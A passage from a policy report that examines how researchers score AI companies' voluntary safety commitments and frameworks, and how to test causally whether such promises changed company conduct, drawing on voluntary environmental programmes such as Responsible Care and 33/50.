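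The Brennan Center had the same difficulty with companies' silence when it reviewed the elections accord. Security justifies some of the silence, but for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments alongside its actions. Such a page doesn't prove that the actions were adequate, but without one, researchers have to guess whether a company has safeguards it hasn't published.

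### Scoring disclosure by itself

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) avoids the problem of companies' silence by scoring only what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens after a model's release. IBM scored highest, and Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15.

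The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this edition was the first to change the original indicators. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If those three had averaged 15 points, the other ten would have averaged 47.5, so the newcomers alone could have accounted for more than a third of the fall. But Meta's score, which the newcomers don't affect, also dropped, from 60 to 31. Part of that drop could come from the changed indicators, and the rest would come from Meta disclosing less.

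Companies can raise their scores by cooperating, because a company that fills in its own report can add facts that an outsider might not find. For the 2024 edition, developers submitted reports and could dispute their scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each through this process. For 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

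This kind of score is useful for holding companies to promises about publication, but much less useful for other promises. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which often want documents about a model before they buy it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling to businesses are considerably more open, especially about the data and computing power behind their models. A bank may need that information, but it is little help in judging whether a model's filters would stop someone trying to make a weapon.

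### Who met the Seoul deadline

Counting published documents is much easier than judging them. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the original sixteen companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last update to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

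METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published a policy by early 2025. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI count the same twelve and name six signatories without one.

| When the company first published a framework | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 to May 2024, before the Seoul promise | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Early 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
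| None | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| In neither SaferAI list | IBM, Samsung |

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, including 10 of the original 16. The count falls to 11 if drafts are excluded, because xAI did not publish its final version until August 2025. It falls to nine if a framework must include capability thresholds.

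Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. Mistral may have a private one, because it has signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework. A private framework would not fulfil Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues also scored the wording of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each criterion, a framework could get 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (as good as possible). One criterion is whether the company's management has a committee dedicated to risk. G42 got 90% because its framework names such a board and lists the officers who sit on it. Meta got 25% for mentioning a leadership team, and most of the others got 0%.

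The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four parts, which count equally towards the total. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | Median company | Every peer's best practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 47% |
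| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores measure how closely each framework's text matches a demanding ideal drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their rules. They don't measure compliance, so a company could keep every promise in a framework that scored 8%.

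The most useful figure in the study is 54%, the score a company could reach using only commitments that at least one company has already made. Companies fall furthest short of this combined best practice in governance. They could copy a bank's internal auditor role or risk committee, so the low scores suggest that most have chosen not to. In analysing risk, even the combined best practice scores only 39%. Every framework scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do this well. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had thought of.

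On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers consider to have the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Nvidia, for instance, promises regular safety drills. It may be easier for a company to make an ambitious promise when its models aren't close to being capable enough to put that promise to the test.

Because the method scores wording, it can detect when a company weakens its text. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, and xAI's scores fell. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI research moving at twice its rate from 2020 to 2024. It also lost marks after replacing this with a reference to "historical rates". Either company might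 have kept the same internal practices, but the public had less to hold it to.

The method doesn't measure whether a threshold is good, so a company could get full marks for clarity by setting a clear threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

According to a footnote in the study, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. This doesn't necessarily mean the scores are biased, since advice from people who know what a good framework contains should improve it. But G42 had help from the organization that scored the frameworks, which the other companies may not have had.

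### Seven reviewers and nine companies

Neither method captures how a company behaves on matters its documents don't cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess this with a panel of seven outside experts. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, but also military work, lobbying, the treatment of whistleblowers and lawsuits over suicides. Much of the index therefore concerns things that no company promised.

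Each reviewer gives the companies letter grades in the areas he or she knows best and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus), averages the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averages the six area scores.

| Company | Average | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
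| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one sentence of the report lists its grade as a C+. If five reviewers graded OpenAI in one area and one of them raised a C to a B, that area's average would rise by 0.2 and the overall average by about 0.03, enough for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline could be due to one reviewer's opinion or to the panel's new member.

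The institute also sends companies a survey, which can uncover facts missing from their public documents. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. The reviewers also complained that no company had run a trial to find out whether its flagship model helps people cause harm.

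The panel's main finding on promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The companies' own texts support this finding. One reviewer also wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That claim is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about rivals in early 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its promise. However, Anthropic had already widened its own exception in October 2024.

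A finding like this can also be unfair to companies that promised more, because a company like Mistral, which never published a detailed promise to pause, had none to weaken. The reviewers seem to have allowed for this, since they gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, and gave Mistral an F.

Mistral made a different objection, telling Axios that the index's method penalises companies that publish their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It said its customers decide how to adapt and use its models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It added that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors", what is safe.

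Mistral's argument is partly fair. One indicator asks whether a company stops customers from removing its safeguards through further training, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish weights, and they scored badly too. But a company can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or answer a survey whether or not it hosts its own models, and Mistral did none of these. Its argument about customers is also a reason to test more before release, because some customers will add no controls.

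### Where the scores agree

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three studies that cover safety promises. The table gives the scores of companies that appear in at least two of these studies.

| Company | Evidence on the White House promises | Wording of the safety framework | Overall conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
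| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

Eight companies have scores in both of the first two columns, and the two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical orders, and about 0 would mean unrelated ones). That is reassuring, because the studies used different questions to assess different promises. But large companies have more staff to write documents, which would raise their scores in both. The studies also aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, though its reviewers chose their own grades.

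The studies rank Meta and Google differently. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and uses fewer phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's panel puts Google well ahead after also considering its research and record. SaferAI's score is the better guide to what Meta has committed to, though the panel's may be more useful for deciding which company to trust.

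### When the reviewers disagree

Two of the White House researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. They attribute many of the 117 disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies had published. The study's four researchers discussed each disputed pair until they agreed on a score, and they published a reason for every score.

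The researchers' 76% agreement rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Slightly more than half of the final answers were "yes", so two people who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 50% of the time. If two careful people who had read the same documents often disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise, the promise was probably too vague.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored three parts of each framework and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who have seen a score may be inclined to accept it, so this check is weaker than having them score separately. But SaferAI publishes its reasons and the passages it relied on, so readers can challenge any of the 780 scores.

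The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps each person's grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether a C came from a panel that agreed or one split between B and D.

### Who pays, and what the scorers believe

The only funding Wang and colleagues disclose is a Stanford fellowship for one of them, Rishi Bommasani, who also helped write the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute depends on donations. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, yet his company xAI did not get a good grade.

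The institute's beliefs probably matter more than its donors. As Axios points out, it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share that concern. This is most likely to affect the grades for "existential safety", where the highest grade was a D+. Leaving that category out would raise Anthropic's average to about 2.9, a B−, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. A reader who thinks the panel is too pessimistic can therefore discount the letter grades and still learn something from the ranking.

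### How to raise a score without becoming safer

OpenAI could have quickly raised its score on the White House promises from 83% to 90% without making its model any safer. Two of the five points it missed were for describing the model's limitations and appropriate uses, and it could have earned both by publishing a thorough page on each. Customers might have found those pages useful.

A company could raise its framework score by changing "may" to "will" and copying its rivals' best clauses. This used to carry no financial risk, but since January 2026 large developers can face fines in California for breaking their own frameworks, so they now have a reason to follow any strict clauses they add.

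The Future of Life Institute's panel gives less credit for documents alone. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. But one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A company might have good reasons not to sign and still be careful with its models.

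Scores based on public documents can also miss real improvements. If a company moved its weights to a much better protected network and told nobody, none of these scores would rise. If it stopped describing its defences publicly because attackers were reading the descriptions, its score could fall. Researchers could reduce both problems by asking people outside the company to confirm what it did. An outside testing team, for example, could report how many days it had to test a model, whether the model's filters were off, and whether the company tried to change its findings.

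## Testing whether a promise changed what a company did

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that outside experts would red-team its major new models. It had already used outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which it released that March. If it did the same for its next model, it kept its promise, but the promise may have made no difference.

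Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what OpenAI would have done without the promise. Researchers have to estimate it from evidence such as the company's earlier conduct or the conduct of companies that promised nothing.

These estimates can go wrong because companies choose whether to sign, a problem researchers call selection. If careful companies sign first, signers will look better than other companies even if signing changes nothing. For instance, Anthropic promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, but it had already published one eight months earlier. Someone who counted signatories' frameworks as results of the Seoul promise would wrongly include that one.

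A company may have other reasons to do what it promised. xAI promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025 but had only a draft by then. It published the final version in August 2025, the same month the European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect. xAI may have published it because of the promise, the law or both.

The answer also depends on what the researcher compares the promise with. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* distinguishes a comparison with business as usual from a harder comparison with another policy, such as regulation. The White House commitments of 2023 could have improved companies' conduct a little and still left the public worse off if they delayed a law that would have improved their conduct a lot.

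### Early signers and late signers

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence before the researchers scored them, so the first group's two extra months probably explain little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better.

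The study cannot show whether signing changed what companies did, because it scored each company only once, after it had signed. If the early signers were already 24 points ahead in June 2023, signing early added nothing. The study also has no comparison group of companies that never signed.

Six of the seven early signers made up the entire membership of the Frontier Model Forum, and they include some of the largest companies in the industry. The seventh, a small start-up called Inflection, scored 37%, and none of the September signers scored lower. This suggests that size or resources mattered more than the date of signing. One company is weak evidence, though, especially since Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

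### Difference-in-differences

Economists often deal with selection by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose five companies promise to give outside testers more time with each new model, and five others promise nothing. The numbers below are invented.

| | Average days for testers, year before the promise | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
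| Signers | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Non-signers | 5 | 8 | +3 |

After the promise, signers give testers eight more days than non-signers. But signers already gave five more days before the promise, so it can't explain the whole gap. Signers also give six more days than they used to, but non-signers added three days without promising anything, perhaps because testing had become more difficult for everyone. Subtracting the non-signers' increase from the signers' increase gives 6 − 3 = 3 days as the estimated effect of the promise.

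That estimate is right only if the signers would also have added three days without the promise. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can verify it directly, but older data can cast doubt on it. Suppose that a year earlier still, signers gave testers five days and non-signers gave them three. The gap then grew from two days to five before the promise, and from five to eight afterwards. It widened by three days both times, so the promise probably had no effect.

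The result also depends on whether the change is measured in days or as a percentage. Going from 10 days to 16 is a 60% increase, and so is going from 5 to 8. If companies tend to expand their testing in proportion to what they already do, the promise again had no effect.

The method can also miss a real effect. If the non-signers gave testers more time to avoid looking careless next to the signers, the promise helped cause the three days that the calculation subtracts.

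### Why AI companies are hard to study this way

Only about a dozen companies build frontier models, and most of the leading ones have signed at least one commitment. Suppose eleven out of twelve sign a promise, and the one that refuses then improves the least. Even if the promise had no effect, that company would have a 1 in 12 chance of coming last.

AI companies also have no common record of their conduct from before they made their promises. American factories, by contrast, have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government's Toxics Release Inventory every year since 1987. California began to require reports from AI developers only in 2026, and the most revealing reports are confidential.

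If companies sign at different times, those that have not yet signed can serve as a comparison for those that have. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* applies this idea to American states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes in different years, and finds that programmes designed to make prevention cheaper led to significant reductions in toxic releases. The White House signing dates are less useful because the first two rounds were two months apart, which is less time than it usually takes to develop a frontier model, and Apple was the only company to sign in the last round, in July 2024.

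When a company drops a promise, researchers can test whether the promise had an effect by comparing the company's conduct before and after. If its conduct soon gets worse, the promise was probably making a difference. If nothing changes, the promise may never have mattered, or the practice may have become a habit.

Internal records could settle some cases without a comparison group. A memo showing that a company postponed a launch because a promised filter wasn't ready would be strong evidence that the promise mattered. A budget showing that the company had funded the filter before anyone proposed the promise would strongly suggest that the promise made no difference.

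Interviews with staff could help researchers find such records, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Harrison points out that a company hoping to avoid regulation wants officials to believe it has good reasons of its own to behave well. A company that wants credit for a pledge has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the pledge's effect. According to Wang and colleagues, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signatories what they had done in the year since signing, and six replied. But a list of actions doesn't show which ones a company would have taken without the pledge.

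The accord of September 2026 gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to test whether a promise changes what companies do. Six companies signed it, Microsoft and Amazon did not, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December. Researchers could record now what all eight do about auditors, internal safety teams and board review, then repeat the exercise in a year. A baseline will be much harder to reconstruct later. The two companies that didn't sign make a small comparison group, and Microsoft already supports outside audits. New laws in New York and Illinois also take effect on 1 January, so their effects will be hard to separate from the accord's.

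### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers know much more about voluntary programmes in older industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

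The programme's codes contained more than a hundred management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had expelled no member for falling short.

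King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That analysis depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and their performance did not change much when they did. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

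The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the same period. Many members could have truthfully said that they had joined Responsible Care and that their pollution had fallen sharply.

Selection worked differently here than it seems to have in AI. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large companies and those with well-known names. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had more to gain from the protection membership offered against criticism. A simple comparison of members and non-members could therefore make a programme look worse than it is.

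Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use such pressure to isolate the part of Dow's decision to join that is unrelated to the Louisiana plant. The method would be less reliable if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

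They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress. One possible explanation, from King and Lenox, is that membership made companies look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter could join, face less pressure and then make less effort.

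The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied accidents separately in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and reached a more favourable conclusion about Responsible Care. This may be because companies have a stronger motive to follow good advice about explosions, which destroy their own equipment and injure their own workers, than about pollution, which mostly harms other people.

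These pollution results apply to a programme in which members graded themselves. The association later required all participants to get outside certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. A company could join by writing a letter that promised a reduction of any size. It received a certificate and faced no penalty if it failed or dropped out. Releases had fallen 55% by 1995, and the EPA called the programme a success.

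Harrison shows how much of that figure disappears under closer examination.

| What the calculation counts | Reduction by 1995 |
| --- | --- |
| All companies, compared with 1988 | 55% |
| All companies, compared with 1990, just before the programme began | 47% |
| Participants' cuts only, as a share of everyone's 1990 releases | 32% |
| Participants' cuts beyond the rate that non-participants achieved, as a share of everyone's 1990 releases | 11% |

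The last row is a difference-in-differences estimate. From 1990 to 1995, participants cut their releases by 55% and non-participants by 36%, a difference of 19 percentage points. Participants accounted for about 58% of all releases in 1990, so the difference equals about 11% of that year's total (19% of 58%).

Harrison thinks the true effect was smaller still. Countries were already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol because they damage the ozone layer, and these two accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* also cites a finding that about 83% of facilities had begun to cut these chemicals before the programme existed.

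Later studies with better data still disagree. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. The facilities that had also made their own commitments did not cut their releases more than the others. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also looked at individual facilities but found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster.

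The two studies used different comparison groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within companies that had joined. If a chief executive who signed the letter told every plant to cut its releases, their method would miss the effect, because plants with and without their own commitments would improve together. Bi and Khanna's wider comparison could detect that effect but is more prone to selection bias, since companies that joined may have differed from those that did not.

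When a facility joins may also matter. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008), a preliminary draft, found that facilities that joined in the first year cut their releases the most, while later joiners did not do significantly better than non-participants. The late joiners may have wanted to benefit from the programme's good reputation without making much effort to cut releases.

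### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

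INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It involved far fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also punish a company that ignored INPO's findings. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Rees's conclusion rests on a detailed case study and is hard to check with difference-in-differences, because every company that ran a nuclear plant in the United States joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is typical of self-regulation in concentrated industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which would have made plants safer with or without INPO.

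Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies than it was for utilities. A utility in Georgia could show its control room to an engineer from a utility in Illinois without helping a competitor, because the two companies served different customers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's systems would see a direct competitor's secrets.

### When voluntary programmes seem to work

The threat of government action is the best-supported condition. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found that American companies cut toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by the growth of conservation groups. That measure is imperfect because places with many conservationists also have many customers who dislike pollution. But in a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two-thirds of industry respondents also said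 that avoiding or postponing regulation was the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements.

Outsiders also have to be able to see the results. Harrison describes a review of 137 European agreements, 118 of which did not require companies to report what their monitoring found. Companies in the 33/50 programme already had to report their releases by law, which made the programme easier to evaluate. But without penalties, measurement was not enough to produce a large effect that researchers could agree on. The magazine *Resources* (2007) found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvement in a set of case studies, and concluded that voluntary programmes were hard to recommend where the aim was a major change in behaviour.

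The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 look a lot like early Responsible Care. They mostly describe processes, companies judge their own compliance, and no association has expelled a company for breaking them. AI companies have since moved somewhat closer to INPO's situation, because the European Commission can now inspect and fine them. INPO's regulator could also shut a plant down, but American officials can shut down an AI model only through improvised measures such as export controls.

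### The evidence on AI companies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated the causal effect of an AI company's voluntary commitment. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they measured what companies could show. They call for companies to disclose what they changed because of their commitments.

The existing evidence consists of testimony from people who were involved, changes in conduct soon after a promise, and comparisons of companies that made a promise with companies that did not.

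| Claim | Kind of evidence | What could test it better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy made it build the ASL-3 safeguards | Testimony, with some support from timing | Records of when it first funded them and whether any launch waited for them |
| Anthropic's policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own | Testimony and timing | Drafts and emails from both companies in 2023 |
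| The Seoul promise led companies to publish frameworks | Timing, and a crude comparison | Publication plans from before May 2024 |
| Signing early improved companies' conduct | Comparison, without earlier data | Scores for the same companies in early 2023 |
| Dropping the pause promise changed Anthropic's conduct | Timing, with no visible change so far | Records of launch decisions before and after February 2026 |

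Anthropic describes its policy as a "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It says it developed increasingly accurate filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it applied in May 2025. The company was assessing its own policy, so it had a reason to judge it favorably. But it had promised protections of this kind in 2023, before any model needed them. Holden Karnofsky has also described pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, which suggests that people inside the company took the policy seriously.

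Other companies added similar protections in 2025. Some already had their own frameworks, so their conduct doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without one. Anthropic also says it could meet the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. Even if the policy did cause the company to build these safeguards, that is little evidence of what it would do if keeping a promise became very expensive.

Anthropic also claims some credit for its rivals' policies, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Both companies had other reasons to adopt them. METR was recommending such policies to the whole industry in September 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November.

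The Seoul deadline provides better evidence. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework in May 2024, six published their first framework, or a draft of one, in early 2025, around the deadline. There is no obvious commercial reason for six companies to publish at almost the same time, so the promise probably affected when they published and perhaps whether they did. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, had no framework in December 2025. But the coming European law could explain some of this, and six of the thirteen published nothing.

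Companies may copy each other's exceptions as well as their promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added conditions about rivals within six months of Anthropic widening its own. But the timing alone doesn't show that they copied Anthropic, since all three faced the same competition.

Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, which seems to offer a useful test of whether a company's behavior changes when a promise is removed. The company did not publicly pause development while the promise was in force and has not done so since, and it kept its ASL-3 protections. The promise may never have affected anything. Alternatively, Anthropic may have dropped it just before it would have started to matter, which fits Karnofsky's account of the decision.

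In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research and kept working. This does not show whether its old policy would have changed what it did. Under that policy, it might have paused, used its exception for rivals or taken longer to admit that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold by then, so nobody can say with confidence whether the old promise would have applied.

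### What tests of released models can add

Researchers could also test released models without relying on what companies publish. They could send the same dangerous requests to models from companies that promised to block such requests and from companies that made no such promise, and count how many each model refuses. This would give them a common measure of conduct, a little like the Toxics Release Inventory.

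Running new tests on old models might recover some of the missing data from before the promises. Anyone who has the weights of a model from early 2023 can give it a test written in 2026. This is much harder for hosted models, because companies retire old versions and change the filters around them.

Testing only current models would have the same weakness as the scores for early White House signers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signers' models refuse 95% of dangerous requests and other companies' models refuse 80%. If the figures before the promise were 85% and 70%, the gap was already 15 percentage points, so the promise probably did not cause it. A company's model may also refuse without any promise, as Google's and Meta's did when Reuters asked them to undress people in photographs, perhaps because the companies feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

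Many promises also have no effect on a model's outputs. The outputs would be the same whether the company kept the model's weights on a researcher's laptop or in a guarded data centre, and whether outside testers had four weeks with the model or none. To study those promises, researchers would need access to the company's records and staff.
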